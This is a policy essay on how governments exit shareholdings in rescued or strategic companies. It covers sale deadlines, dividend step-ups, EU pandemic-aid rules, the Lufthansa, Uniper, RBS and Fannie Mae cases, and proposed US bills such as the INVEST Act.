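
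DCSA, however, protects a company's secrets from its owner, while an oversight body needs to protect its own plans from the state's ownership office. The barrier would therefore have to separate those two offices. Rules inside the company would help with visits and board papers but would not stop two officials in the same ministry from talking informally.

A foreign owner's profits also do not threaten the purpose of the American system, which is to protect secrets. The Pentagon can therefore let BAE, a British company, keep all the profits of its American arm. When a state owns the shares, however, its interest in their price is itself a danger to oversight, and copying the firewall would not reduce that interest.

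The inspector's independence is the hardest part to copy. DCSA can be strict with a British or Italian parent because it doesn't work for that parent, share its profits or need its approval for next year's budget. At L3Harris, the same department inspects the company's security and owns its preferred shares. DCSA can still check that the company protects its secrets, but it isn't responsible for checking whether the Pentagon's investment influences the Pentagon's contracts. A foreign owner that ignores the rules can also lose a valuable clearance, whereas the state may lose nothing if an official leaks a pending ruling to the state's own investors.

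A department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could investigate such a leak. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and removed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. GAO is better placed because it works for Congress. It can examine records and publish its findings, as it did with DCSA, but it cannot block a meeting, suspend a contract or order the Pentagon to sell its stake.

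## Deadlines for selling, and whether they were met

Voting pledges, trusts and firewalls leave the state with a shareholder's financial interest in the firm, which only a sale ends. Ministers who intend to sell can nearly always find a reason to wait, so lawmakers and deal lawyers have tried to write the state's exit into the terms of the holding from the start.

### Five kinds of exit term

| Exit term | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
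|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The state must sell by a set day | Germany had to sell its Lufthansa shares by October 2023 | Other investors know when the state has to sell |
| Target window | The state announces a period in which it means to sell | The US Treasury gave itself 12 to 15 months to sell its last General Motors shares | Usually nobody can enforce it |
| Trigger event | A specified event leads to a sale or makes one possible | The US government can force Westinghouse to list if its value passes $30 billion | The event may never happen |
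| Rising cost | The state's money becomes dearer the longer the firm keeps it | The dividend on the US Treasury's bank shares rose from 5 to 9 percent | A weak firm can't afford to leave |
| Automatic conversion or loss of votes | The shares change on a set date or event, without a further decision | France, Germany and Spain can't vote Airbus shares above their caps | The financial interest remains |

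These terms differ mainly in who has to act. A fixed date requires the state to act. A rising cost falls on the firm, so it works well for preferred shares, which the firm can usually buy back, but poorly for ordinary shares, which the state can refuse to sell. Automatic terms need no decision from anyone. For example, a contract could provide that any shares the state still owns on 1 January 2030 lose their votes. This would give a state that valued its votes a reason to sell earlier, but would have no effect on a state that had bought non-voting shares.

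### Hard dates and soft dates

A deadline that nobody can move makes the state a forced seller, and every other investor knows it. Suppose a state owns 400 million shares in a listed company, and investors trade 50 million of the company's shares on an ordinary day. To avoid pushing the price down, the state sells no more than a tenth of the daily volume, or 5 million shares:

400 million ÷ 5 million = 80 trading days

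That is about four months. Now suppose ministers hold out for a better price until only 20 trading days remain. The state must then sell 20 million shares a day:

20 million ÷ 50 million = 40 percent of the daily volume

At $50 a share the holding is worth $20 billion, so every 1 percent that the rush takes off the average price costs the public $200 million. Other investors can work this out too, and can either wait to buy until the price falls or sell borrowed shares early and replace them for less while the state is selling.

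A soft deadline helps the government avoid having to sell at a low price, but it tends to slip, because officials will have to explain the public's loss if they sell just before the price rises and are rarely questioned for waiting another six months. Waiting can also bring in more money. At AIG, the deadline that two senators proposed would have cost the Treasury at least $8.7 billion.

Selling in instalments reduces the problem. If the state in the example had to sell 100 million shares in each of four years, it would need only 20 of the roughly 250 trading days in a year, and other investors wouldn't know which ones. If ministers still delayed too long, they would have to rush the sale of 100 million shares instead of 400 million. The state could also fix a latest start date for sales, for example by handing its shares to an independent bank 160 trading days before the deadline. The bank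 could then sell at half the speed of the original plan.

### The rising dividend on American bank shares

The preferred shares that the US Treasury bought under TARP paid a 5 percent dividend for five years and 9 percent after that. Such an increase, called a step-up, is meant to persuade the firm to repay without being ordered to.

Whether a step-up in the rate leads a firm to repay the government depends on what the firm would pay elsewhere. A bank that could raise money from private investors at 7 percent has a reason to keep the government's money at 5 percent and repay it when the rate reaches 9 percent. If private investors would charge 12 percent, the bank will keep the government's money even at 9 percent. A step-up therefore tends to remove the state from healthy firms and leave it with the weakest ones.

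The largest banks left TARP years before the dividend rose. Ten of them repaid about $68 billion in June 2009, and Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo repaid a combined $90 billion that December. They probably repaid early mainly to escape the limits on executives' bonuses, which Congress had tightened in February 2009 in the same law that made early repayment easier. The people who decided whether a bank would repay often had bonuses that depended on the decision.

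Smaller banks took longer. In 2011 more than a hundred of them moved to a cheaper government programme for small-business lending, which replaced one public stake with another. From 2012 the Treasury auctioned its shares in many of the rest, often for less than it had paid. By early 2014, shortly after the dividend began to rise, fewer than 100 of the 707 institutions were still in the original programme. Overall, the Treasury got back more than it had invested.

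The banks' hurry to leave TARP pressured their supervisors, who had to approve each repayment. In November 2009 supervisors told the largest remaining banks to raise $1 of new common stock for every $2 they repaid. TARP's special inspector general found in 2011 that the supervisors had relaxed this standard within weeks and let some banks leave with less new capital. So an exit term that makes delay painful for a firm can weaken its oversight if its regulator controls the exit. Supervisors would find it harder to relax the repayment conditions if they had to publish them before any bank applied.

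### Europe's rules for pandemic rescues

The European Commission, which polices government aid to companies in the EU, wrote a more elaborate version in May 2020, when governments were buying shares in firms that the pandemic had hurt. Lexxion's *The 2020 Temporary State aid Framework and Recapitalisation of Undertakings* quotes the rules on step-ups, and Cleary Gottlieb's *EU General Court Strikes Down Commission Decisions* (2023), by a law firm that represented Ryanair, describes the requirement for a restructuring plan:

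| Time since the investment | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1 year | A large firm needed a credible exit plan if the state's money still came to a quarter or more of its equity |
| 4 years | The state's return rose by at least 10 percent unless it had sold at least 40 percent of its shares |
| 6 years | The return rose again unless the state had sold everything, and the government had to submit a restructuring plan if its support still came to 15 percent or more of the firm's equity |

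Firms also couldn't pay dividends to private shareholders until they had repaid the state, and their executives couldn't receive bonuses until the firm had repaid at least three-quarters.

A government could take the higher return as free shares. Suppose it owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and sells none in the first four years. It then receives one more share, and its stake rises to:

11 ÷ 101 = 10.9 percent

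The other shareholders' stakes shrink slightly, so they have a reason to press for a buyback. But the state now has a larger financial interest in the firm. In the earlier example of a safety order that cost an AI developer $20 billion, the state's loss would grow from $2 billion to about $2.2 billion. The state would also be rewarded for not selling. Paying the step-up in cash would leave the state's share of the firm unchanged, while taking away some of the state's shares would make the state bear the cost of delay.

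In May 2023 the EU's General Court rejected the Commission's view that a low purchase price could substitute for a step-up when Denmark and Sweden bought shares in the airline SAS. The two states had bought new shares in 2020 at 1.16 Swedish kronor each, 86.7 percent below the recent market price. The Commission reasoned that this discount gave them a larger share of the company than they would have had by paying the market price and collecting the step-up later. As Lexxion explains, a discount affects the firm only on the day the state buys, while a step-up makes the holding more burdensome over time. The Commission had also argued that the airlines found state shareholders undesirable, but according to Cleary Gottlieb, the court considered that too subjective to count.

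None of this would have got Denmark and Sweden out of SAS, because the company had no money to buy their shares, however expensive they became. SAS sought protection from its creditors in July 2022. In 2024, before the first step-up could have taken effect, new investors took it over and the old shares became worthless.

### Lufthansa, sold a year early

Germany sold its stake in Lufthansa about a year before the deadline. Its Economic Stabilisation Fund bought 20 percent of the airline for €306 million in summer 2020, as part of a €6 billion investment that was mostly "silent participations", which work somewhat like loans. Lufthansa Group's *Stabilization of Deutsche Lufthansa AG successfully completed* gives the deadline for selling the shares as October 2023. Lufthansa repaid the government's loans and deposits in November 2021, and the fund sold its last shares in September 2022.

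Over several weeks in the summer of 2022, the fund cut its stake in Lufthansa from 14.09 percent to less than 10 percent, according to its law firm, Hogan Lovells. It then sold its last 74.4 million shares, about 6.2 percent of the company, in a single block for €455 million. This was about €6.12 a share, compared with the €2.56 it had paid in 2020. Cyprus Mail's *German government sells remaining Lufthansa shares* (2022) reported a profit of €760 million on the whole investment in shares.

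Lufthansa's shares traded 4.4 percent lower after Germany sold its final block, according to Gulf News' *Germany sells full stake in Lufthansa at 760 million profit*. Germany had more than a year left before its deadline and could have waited for a better day, but a state with two weeks left might have had to accept a larger fall.

Lufthansa had reason to welcome the sale, because the last conditions of the rescue ended only when the state had sold all its shares. The interest on the silent participations was also due to rise from 4 percent to 9.5 percent by 2027, which encouraged Lufthansa to repay them early. But passengers had returned and the share price had more than doubled, so Germany might well have sold by 2023 without a deadline.

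The legal dispute over the aid has lasted much longer than the shareholding. Ryanair and Condor, two rival airlines, challenged the Commission's approval, and the General Court annulled it in May 2023. The EU's highest court upheld the annulment on 23 April 2026, but only because of the price at which Germany could have converted €1 billion of the aid into shares (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the Commission's decision*, 2026). The pandemic rules required a discount of at least 5 percent from a theoretical market price, but the Commission had accepted other methods that could produce a higher price.

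The higher court rejected the General Court's finding that the Commission should have demanded a mechanism to make Lufthansa buy back the state's shares. It held that the General Court had been too strict with the Commission, which needs broad discretion in complicated economic matters. Governments therefore seem to have more freedom in designing an exit than the SAS ruling suggested. Any substitute method must still have similar "incentive effects on the exit of the State", according to the aviation news service ch-aviation.

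The Commission opened a new investigation of the aid in 2024. Ryanair wants Lufthansa to pay back €200 million of benefits and complains that the investigation is too slow. *Ryanair scheitert mit Klage gegen EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the General Court rejected Ryanair's attempt to force an interim recovery. Any money that Lufthansa has to return would go to the German government, so Germany still has a small financial interest in the Commission's ruling four years after selling its last share.

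### Uniper and the end of 2028

The deadline for Germany's other large rescue has not yet passed. Uniper, a gas and power company, nearly collapsed in 2022 when Russia cut its gas deliveries, and the government took over more than 99 percent of it. Euronews (2022) reported that the Commission approved the rescue on condition that Germany present a credible exit strategy by the end of 2023 and reduce its stake to no more than 25 percent plus one share by the end of 2028.

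*Berlin Kicks Off Uniper Sale as It Eyes Utility Mega-Deal* (Brendel and Henning, 2026) reports that officials and their advisers spent months of that time studying an alternative and produced several reports on it. The alternative was a merger with SEFE, another gas company that Germany nationalised in the crisis. The government opened the sale of Uniper only in May 2026. At that point it expected to finish by November, with a possible stock-market listing in January 2027, according to Enerdata's *Germany starts process to privatise Uniper by selling its shares*.

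The government missed its November target. Bidders submitted indicative offers in September, and trend's *RWE-Interesse an Uniper konkreter* (2026) names the Czech group EPH, Norway's Equinor, the investment firm Apollo, and two partnerships, one between the German utility RWE and the investor KKR and the other between the Canadian pension fund CPPIB and Brookfield. On 13 November, Reuters' *Exclusive-Brookfield, CPPIB consortium enters next round in Uniper sales process, sources say* (2026) reported that CPPIB and Brookfield had reached the next round and that EPH had not. Bidders had yet to submit binding offers, and the government was still considering a listing instead. It has two years left before the outside deadline, so the delay matters little by itself, but it shows how differently officials can treat such a deadline and a target they set themselves.

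Waiting has probably raised Uniper's sale price so far. Euronext's *Potential Uniper buyers include Canada's CPPIB, Czech EPH, sources say* put the company's value at €8.8 billion to €11.4 billion, and Reuters later put it at up to €14 billion. The 74.12 percent that Germany may sell is worth about €1.9 billion more at the later upper figure than at the earlier one. Baystreet.ca's *Uniper Profits Surge as Germany Prepares to Sell Energy Giant* reported that Uniper's adjusted net income more than doubled in the first half of 2026, so some of the rise may reflect a healthier company.

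The share price is a poor guide to what Germany should accept. On news of the sale they rose almost 10 percent to €53.70, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor (2026) reported in *Uniper shares soar on German govt plan to slash stake*. Uniper has about 416 million shares, so that price implies a value of about €22 billion, far more than bidders seem likely to pay. Fewer than 1 percent of the shares are in private hands, so a few trades can move the price. A minister who accepts €14 billion could be accused of selling too cheaply, which is another reason to hesitate.

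The penalties for delay are weak. Uniper's executives can't receive bonuses until the exit is complete, but they have no power to sell the government's shares. Uniper also may not buy stakes in other companies unless the purchase is essential to its business. According to OSW's *EC conditionally approves state aid to Uniper and SEFE* (2023), this limit lapses at the end of 2026 even if Germany has sold nothing. The deadline for selling is two years later.

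Even if Germany meets the deadline, it will keep a financial interest in Uniper. It plans to retain 25 percent plus one share, a "blocking minority" that lets it stop major changes to the company. A ministry spokeswoman quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Germany starts sale of bailed-out energy firm Uniper* (2026) defended the plan as a way to protect the country's energy supply. If Uniper is valued at €14 billion, the remaining stake would be worth about €3.5 billion, and a ruling that cut the company's value by 4 percent would cost the state about €140 million. A golden share limited to energy security could give the state a similar veto without that financial interest, though it would have to satisfy the EU's courts.

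### The RBS branches that nobody bought

The Commission's authority was not enough to make RBS meet every deadline in Britain. When the Commission approved the bank's rescue in December 2009, it ordered RBS to sell several businesses so that public money would not give it an advantage over competitors. RBS sold its card-payments business, WorldPay, in 2010 and its last shares in the insurer Direct Line in February 2014, ten months before the deadline.

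RBS never sold a group of about 300 branches that served many small firms. The original deadline was the end of 2013. Santander agreed in August 2010 to buy them for about £1.65 billion but withdrew in October 2012, after long delays in separating the branches' computer systems from the rest of RBS. The Commission extended the deadline to the end of 2017. RBS then tried to turn the branches into an independent bank called Williams & Glyn, spent well over £1 billion on the project, and abandoned it in August 2016.

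In February 2017 the British Treasury proposed that RBS keep the branches and instead fund grants to smaller banks and pay for some of its business customers to switch to them. The Commission accepted a version of this in September, worth more than £750 million. The Treasury owned more than 70 percent of RBS, so it was negotiating over a condition that affected the value of its own stake. It had a respectable argument, since the money could help competitors sooner than trying again to sell the branches. But RBS had already missed the first deadline, and the Commission changed the obligation before the second deadline rather than force a sale.

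Lloyds faced a similar order and came much closer to complying. Its first buyer, the Co-operative Bank, also withdrew, in April 2013. Lloyds then listed the branches on the stock market as TSB in June 2014 and sold its remaining shares to the Spanish bank Sabadell in 2015, within an extended deadline. TSB could open before it had its own computer systems because it rented Lloyds's for several years, whereas RBS had tried to build a separate system first. A firm that expects to sell part of its business by a fixed date therefore has to make that part separable early, however willing the buyers are.

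### Two deadlines from Congress

Sallie Mae, the American student-loan company, cut its ties to the federal government well ahead of schedule. Congress created it in 1972 to buy student loans from banks. Private investors owned it, but the president appointed a third of its directors, and it could borrow cheaply because lenders assumed the government backed it. A 1996 law let the shareholders turn it into an ordinary company, provided they dissolved the old federally chartered body by 30 September 2008.

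Shareholders agreed in 1997, and the company dissolved the old body on 29 December 2004, almost four years early. It had good reasons to hurry, because the old body's federal charter restricted it largely to student loans, and since 1993 the old body had paid the government a yearly fee of 0.3 percent on most of the loans it held. The company's new private affiliates could enter other businesses and did not pay the fee. By then the company could also replace its cheap federal borrowing by selling bonds backed by student loans. Sallie Mae is an encouraging example for ending special privileges but a weaker one for ending a shareholding, because the government had no shares to sell and no official had to choose a price or take the blame for a low one.

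Intelsat, a satellite operator, took much longer to do what Congress wanted. It began in 1964 as an organisation of governments and had more than 140 member countries by 2000. National telephone companies, many of them state-owned, held the investment shares. American lawmakers feared that governments would protect Intelsat from competition in their home markets, so a law of March 2000 required it to become a private company and sell shares to the public by 1 October 2001. The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecom regulator, could extend the deadline to the end of 2002.

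Intelsat became a private company in July 2001, but the market for telecom shares had collapsed. Congress postponed the deadline for the share sale in 2002 and again in May 2004. In October 2004 it allowed Intelsat to skip the public sale, which the original law had required, if its old owners gave up enough of the company in another way. A group of private equity firms bought the company for about $3 billion in January 2005. This gave Congress the new owners it wanted, more than three years after the original deadline.

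There was a reasonable case for each extension, because a forced listing in 2002 would have raised little money. Still, Intelsat's owners learned that they could ask the body that had set the date to change it. Germany can't extend its Uniper deadline alone, since only the Commission can change it.

### Why some deadlines held

| Case | First deadline | Result | Outside enforcer | Cost of delay | Willing buyer | Healthy firm |
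|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest US banks | None, but a higher dividend after five years | Mostly repaid by December 2009 | No | Pay limits | The banks themselves | Mostly |
| Lufthansa | October 2023 | Sold September 2022 | European Commission | Remaining rescue conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Sallie Mae | September 2008 | Finished December 2004 | US Treasury | Fee and limits on business | Not needed | Yes |
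| RBS branches | December 2013 | Never sold | European Commission | Mostly the expense of preparing a sale | Withdrew | No, and hard to separate |
| Intelsat | October 2001 | New owners January 2005 | US telecom regulator, but Congress moved the date | Possible limits on its US business | Not until 2004 | Yes, in a bad market |
| Uniper | December 2028 | Sale under way | European Commission | Limits on bonuses and purchases | Several bidders | Yes |

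Six cases are too few to measure the effect of any one condition, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. Healthy firms both attract buyers and can afford to repay. Stakes in these firms would also be the easiest for a state to sell without a deadline, so early sales, such as that of the Lufthansa stake, provide little evidence of the deadline's effect.

An outside enforcer seems to help but isn't enough to ensure that deadlines are met. The Commission backed both the Lufthansa deadline, which Germany met, and the RBS deadline, which the bank missed. At Uniper, the Commission's involvement has at least produced a date that German ministers can't quietly drop. The British government, by contrast, set its own target of the financial year 2023–24 for selling its last NatWest shares and later postponed it twice.

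A penalty for delay works best when it falls on someone who can end the delay. Pay limits at the large American banks fell on the executives who could arrange repayment, and the fee at Sallie Mae fell on a company that could move its loans elsewhere. When a state owns ordinary shares, the firm can't end the holding by itself, so the penalty has to fall on the state. The state could lose its votes at the deadline, for example, or have to hand its shares to an independent seller. The Commission often uses the second method in mergers, where a trustee can sell a business without a minimum price if the company fails to sell it as promised. A trustee would sell the state's shares even when ministers preferred to wait, but taxpayers might lose a lot of money, so the trustee should have several months to sell and a limit on daily sales.

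### Bad news during a sale

A state in the middle of a sale has a reason to want unwelcome rulings to come later. In the example of the 400 million shares, suppose the firm's oversight body is about to publish a safety finding that will lower the share price by 4 percent, from $50 to $48. While the state is selling 5 million shares a day, each day of delay saves it:

5 million × $2 = $10 million

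Holding back the finding for the whole 80-day sale would save $800 million. If the state sold everything in one block, delaying the finding by one day could save the full $800 million. Gradual sales therefore give officials less reason to ask for a short delay, though the temptation lasts for four months.

A hard deadline gives ministers more reason to pressure the oversight body, because they can't respond to a bad finding by waiting for the share price to recover. Britain could choose when to sell its stake in RBS, and it waited for the price to recover while American prosecutors were investigating the bank. The oversight body also knows the deadline, so a cautious official may postpone a bad finding without being asked.

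A selling state may want favourable competition rulings and subsidy terms as well as delay. RWE already competes with Uniper, so a competition authority would probably have to examine a purchase by RWE and KKR. If they make the highest offer, the German government will gain from a quick approval. If Germany's own competition office handles the case, the economy minister can legally overrule a refusal. The government has also planned subsidies for new gas-fired power plants, which Uniper has said it wants to build, and generous terms would make the company more valuable to bidders.

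An oversight body can partly protect itself by publishing its decision dates before a sale starts and giving written reasons for any change. This helps with routine rulings but not with investigations that are still secret. For those, the state could promise to compensate buyers if a regulator later acts on serious problems that it knew about before the sale. In the example, a state that delayed the safety finding until day 81 would then have to pay back the $800 million it had saved. Such a promise would be fairly easy to write into a contract with one buyer for Uniper, but much harder to honour when thousands of investors have bought the shares on a stock exchange and some have already sold them.

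## Stakes without an end date, and bills in Congress to set one

The longest-running American rescue never had a deadline. In September 2008 the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that buy home loans from lenders, package them into bonds and guarantee the payments to bondholders. Together they back roughly half of American mortgages. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called the takeover a "time out" while politicians decided what the companies should become, but the government still controls both as of December 2026.

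### What the Treasury received in 2008

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which Congress had created weeks earlier to regulate the two companies, put them into conservatorship. A conservator runs a troubled firm with the powers of its directors and shareholders, and is meant to restore it to financial health. FHFA therefore had to supervise two companies it was also running.

The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, and later more, to keep it solvent. In return, the Treasury received preferred shares with a 10 percent dividend and warrants to buy 79.9 percent of each company's common stock for almost nothing. The companies could not buy back the preferred shares while the Treasury's promise lasted. They also needed the Treasury's consent to leave conservatorship, so the Treasury could veto the regulator's decision to end the rescue. The Treasury and the regulator relaxed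 that veto in January 2021 and restored it in January 2025.

The deal set no date for selling anything.

### The 2012 profit sweep

By mid-2012 the Treasury had put $187.5 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the dividend came to about $19 billion a year. When the companies could not afford the dividend, they drew more Treasury money to pay it, which raised the next one. In August 2012 FHFA and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with a sweep of nearly all the companies' profits, so a company that made no profit would pay nothing.

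The housing market was already recovering. In 2013 the companies paid the Treasury $130 billion:

$130 billion − $19 billion = $111 billion more than the old dividend

By 2019, when the government let them start keeping their profits, they had paid about $301 billion on $191 billion of support, but none of the payments had reduced the $191 billion they owed.

The sweep was a respectable response to a real problem, because the Treasury's support was due to become limited in 2013 and dividends paid with borrowed money would have reduced it. But the Treasury could have solved that problem by suspending the dividend in bad years. It didn't need to take everything in good years. In August 2023 a federal jury found that the sweep had broken an implied promise to private shareholders and awarded them $612 million.

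Since 2019, each dollar of profit that the companies keep has added a dollar to the amount the Treasury must receive before other shareholders get anything. At the end of 2024 this claim, called the liquidation preference, stood at about $340 billion, while the companies' combined net worth was about $154 billion. If they earn and keep another $25 billion, both figures rise by $25 billion, so they cannot close the gap by retaining profits. An ordinary step-up, by contrast, gives a firm a reason to repay the state.

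### Why successive governments stayed

Money is the simplest explanation. In December 2011 Congress added a tenth of a percentage point to the fee the companies charge for guaranteeing new mortgages, to help pay for a temporary payroll tax cut. That is about $300 a year on a $300,000 loan. In 2021 Congress extended the charge to help pay for roads and bridges. It could have taxed private companies in the same way, but firms under government control can't realistically object.

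Control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lets an administration use them to pursue its policies. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the purchase of $200 billion of mortgage bonds to bring down mortgage rates, and FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, said the two companies would do the buying. Pulte had made himself chairman of both in March 2025. National Mortgage News' *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae* reported in August 2026 that all the departures were involuntary, and that advances in artificial intelligence had made some of the jobs unnecessary. A private owner might have cut the same jobs, but could not have used the companies' balance sheets to pursue a president's promise on mortgage rates.

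As long as the Treasury keeps its stakes, its secretary also avoids having to choose between a low sale price and a large windfall for existing private shareholders, and having to explain the result. New investors will pay little for the companies while the Treasury has first claim on $340 billion. If it gives up part of that claim, the windfall goes to shareholders including hedge funds that bought their shares cheaply after 2008.

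Congress made it easier to delay an exit from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In 2013 Senators Corker and Warner, whose 2009 bill would have put other rescue stakes into a trust with a deadline, proposed replacing the two companies. A later version passed the Senate Banking Committee in 2014 but never reached a full Senate vote. In December 2015 Congress barred the Treasury from selling its preferred shares before 2018 without new legislation, a provision Corker and Warner had also championed. They wanted to stop an administration from releasing the companies unreformed, but the provision set an earliest date for the state's exit instead of a deadline.

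### A regulator that signed for the companies

A bank supervisor is supposed to make banks keep enough capital to survive losses. FHFA suspended Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's capital requirements in October 2008, which made sense when they had no capital left. Four years later, as their conservator, it signed the agreement that sent their profits to the Treasury and reduced the capital they could keep towards zero. A regulator that was not also the conservator would have been unlikely to let a private owner take all the profits of two firms this important.

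FHFA did not always do what the Treasury wanted. Mark Calabria, who became its director in 2019, wanted to release the companies and wrote a demanding capital rule to prepare them. On 23 June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Collins v. Yellen* that the president could dismiss FHFA's director at will, and President Biden replaced Calabria the same day. The president therefore now controls both the department that owns the preferred shares and the agency that regulates the companies.

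### The argument from stability

Defenders of the arrangement reasonably argue that a badly managed release could raise mortgage rates for millions of people. Investors accept low returns on the companies' bonds because they trust the government to prevent a default, and the 30-year fixed-rate mortgage depends heavily on that trust.

But this is a reason for the Treasury's promise of support, about $254 billion of which remains unused. It doesn't justify the sweep, which left the companies with almost no capital for years. They had so little that when a tax cut lowered the accounting value of some of their assets, they had to draw another $4 billion in early 2018. The government insures deposits at thousands of banks for a fee without owning the banks, and it could guarantee mortgage bonds on similar terms. A permanent guarantee would need a law, however, which Congress has failed to pass.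 The need for stability is a decent reason to delay a sale, but not to go eighteen years without planning one.

### Where Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stand

In August 2025 the administration was considering selling 5 to 15 percent of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which officials hoped would value the companies at $500 billion or more, but the sale did not happen. In June 2026 Pulte also became the country's spy chief, which analysts expected to delay privatisation further (Martinez, 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*). On 20 October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he imagined "tackling the ownership structure" in "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). By mid-November, *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae* (Pascus, 2026) described the effort in the past tense.

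The Treasury's warrants for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stock expire on 7 September 2028. Sinnock (2026), in *Influential investor updates Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac outlook*, reports that the investor Michael Burry is watching the liquidation preference and a 2028 deadline, presumably this one. The expiry date will probably lead the state to take a larger stake. The warrants cover about 4.7 billion Fannie Mae shares at a thousandth of a cent each, so exercising them would cost about $47,000. A treasury secretary who let them lapse would give up most of the company's common stock. The easy decision is to exercise them, which would leave the Treasury with nearly 80 percent of both companies and no date for selling.

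If the market then valued the companies' common stock at $500 billion, a capital rule that cut this by 4 percent would cost the Treasury:

0.799 × 0.04 × $500 billion = about $16 billion

That is eight times the loss in the example of the AI developer, and the president could dismiss the person who writes the rule.

### Ending the power to buy, and ending the holding

Under a sunset in the 2008 law, the Treasury's power to buy the two companies' securities ended on 31 December 2009, but the Treasury still owns what it had bought by then. Shareholders later argued that the 2012 sweep amounted to a new purchase after the deadline, but the courts let the sweep stand.

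A sunset can apply to the state's power to buy stakes, which limits how many it can acquire, or to its holding of them, which limits how long each one can affect its decisions. Legislators can easily confuse the two, since both put a date in the law and let a sponsor call the policy temporary. The date on the holding matters much more for oversight, because a stake the state already owns puts the same pressure on a regulator whether or not the state can buy more.

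Three American proposals of 2026 deal with these two questions very differently:

| | INVEST Act | House Defense Production Act bill | Senate defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes covered | Every federal stake, warrant and golden share | New stakes bought with the Defense Production Act Fund | New stakes bought by the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital |
| New power to buy | None | Yes | Yes, until the end of 2037 |
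| Limit on size | None | 15 percent of a company, for the whole government | 40 percent of the equity invested, $500 million and half the ownership |
| Duty to sell | Within 8 years | As soon as "commercially feasible", with regard to national security | None |

### Eight years to sell everything

Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced the *Investing in National Values, Economy, Strategy, and Tomorrow (INVEST) Act* in June 2026. The bill would require each federal agency to identify its stakes in privately owned, for-profit companies and "liquidate" them within eight years of the bill becoming law. For stakes that an agency acquires later, the eight years would run from the purchase. All proceeds would go to the Treasury to pay down the national debt.

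The bill's best feature is its broad coverage. It applies to common and preferred shares, partnership interests, warrants that cannot yet be exercised, and golden shares. It also applies to a contractual right to force a stock-market listing if the purpose is to acquire shares, which might include the government's arrangement with Westinghouse. An agency could not avoid the bill's requirements by swapping its shares for warrants, as it could under a law that covered only shares.

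The bill's short text makes no exception for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which have private shareholders and make profits, so the Treasury would arguably have to dispose of a claim of more than $340 billion. It also does not exempt the Development Finance Corporation, the government's development bank, whose equity programme has invested in nearly seventy funds, companies and projects abroad. Henagan describes the programme as "highly patient", with holdings that could last as long as a decade. An eight-year limit would force some of them to end early.

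The bill's deadline is harder to apply to golden shares. The government can't sell its share in U.S. Steel, so "liquidate" would have to mean giving it up. The bill covers stakes that a "Federal agency" holds, but the company's charter gives the veto to Donald Trump by name while he is president. Courts have held that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. If they read this bill the same way, the deadline might not apply to the veto until Trump leaves office and the veto passes to two departments.

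### The INVEST Act applied to Intel

If Congress had passed the bill in June 2026, when Husted introduced it, the Commerce Department would have until June 2034 to sell the Intel shares it already held. A share that left escrow in 2028 might count as a new purchase, with a deadline in 2036. If Commerce used its warrants just before they expired in August 2030, it might keep the shares it bought with them until 2038. The bill also does not clearly stop an agency from resetting the deadline by exchanging old shares for new ones.

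Commerce would not have to sell in stages. The Treasury sold its AIG shares, a larger holding, in six offerings over 19 months. At that pace, Commerce could wait until November 2032 to start selling and still meet the June 2034 deadline, keeping its current financial interest until then.

The bill has no rule on how agencies vote their shares before selling them. At Intel, the existing pledge would still require Commerce to vote with the board, with three exceptions, but at other companies an agency could vote as it liked for eight years. Legislators worried about political influence could have removed the voting rights on the first day, at no cost to taxpayers, and left the sale for later.

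There is no waiver, so officials could not cite a low share price to delay the sale, as the trustees in the 2009 bill could have done. Intel and its investors could therefore plan around a firm date. The drawback is that if chip shares crashed in early 2034, Commerce would have to sell at a low price or break the law. Congress could still pass an extension, as it did repeatedly for Intelsat, so the lack of a waiver mostly means that any request for more time would have to go to Congress in public.

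Commerce might face few consequences for breaking the law by missing the deadline. The bill names no enforcer and sets no penalty, and the shares would neither lose their votes nor pass to a trustee. A competitor that could prove harm might ask a court to order the sale, but that could take years. In Uniper's case, the enforcer is the European Commission, which is at least separate from the government that has to sell.

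The bill also leaves Commerce as both seller and regulator. The department would choose the day of the sale while it was deciding which chips Intel could export. At the early December share price, a licence that raised Intel's shares by 4 percent just before the sale would add about $1 billion to the proceeds. The money would go to the national debt instead of Commerce's budget, which would help deter officials who want to fund their own programmes but do less to restrain a commerce secretary who wanted to announce a record profit. The sale would barely reduce the debt, which exceeds $38 trillion, because the whole Intel stake is worth less than a tenth of one percent of that.

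### "As soon as commercially feasible"

Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, has proposed a different approach in a bill to renew the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national security. According to Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies*, the bill would raise the maximum size of the Defense Production Act Fund from $750 million to $2 billion and let any agency head on the committee that coordinates the act use the fund to buy shares. The treasury secretary would first have to find that the company could not raise equity privately on reasonable terms.

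Reason objects that 15 percent of a multibillion-dollar company is still a large stake. The size of the fund would often matter more than the percentage. Even if the committee spent the whole $2 billion on one firm, it could buy 15 percent only of a company worth up to:

$2 billion ÷ 0.15 = $13.3 billion

Fifteen percent of Intel would cost about $45 billion, so the cap would mainly affect smaller companies, such as miners and magnet makers.

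The duty to sell "as soon as commercially feasible" could still let the committee keep a stake for years. Shares in a listed company are easy to sell on any trading day, so the duty might mean selling them at once, but shares in a private start-up may have no buyer for a decade. More importantly, the committee must take national security into account, and Reason argues that this would let it hold the shares indefinitely. That seems right, since the agencies that bought a stake for security reasons would also judge whether those reasons still applied. A better clause would require an outsider to approve keeping the stake, or make the committee publish its reasons every year it did so.

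### The Senate's equity account for the Pentagon

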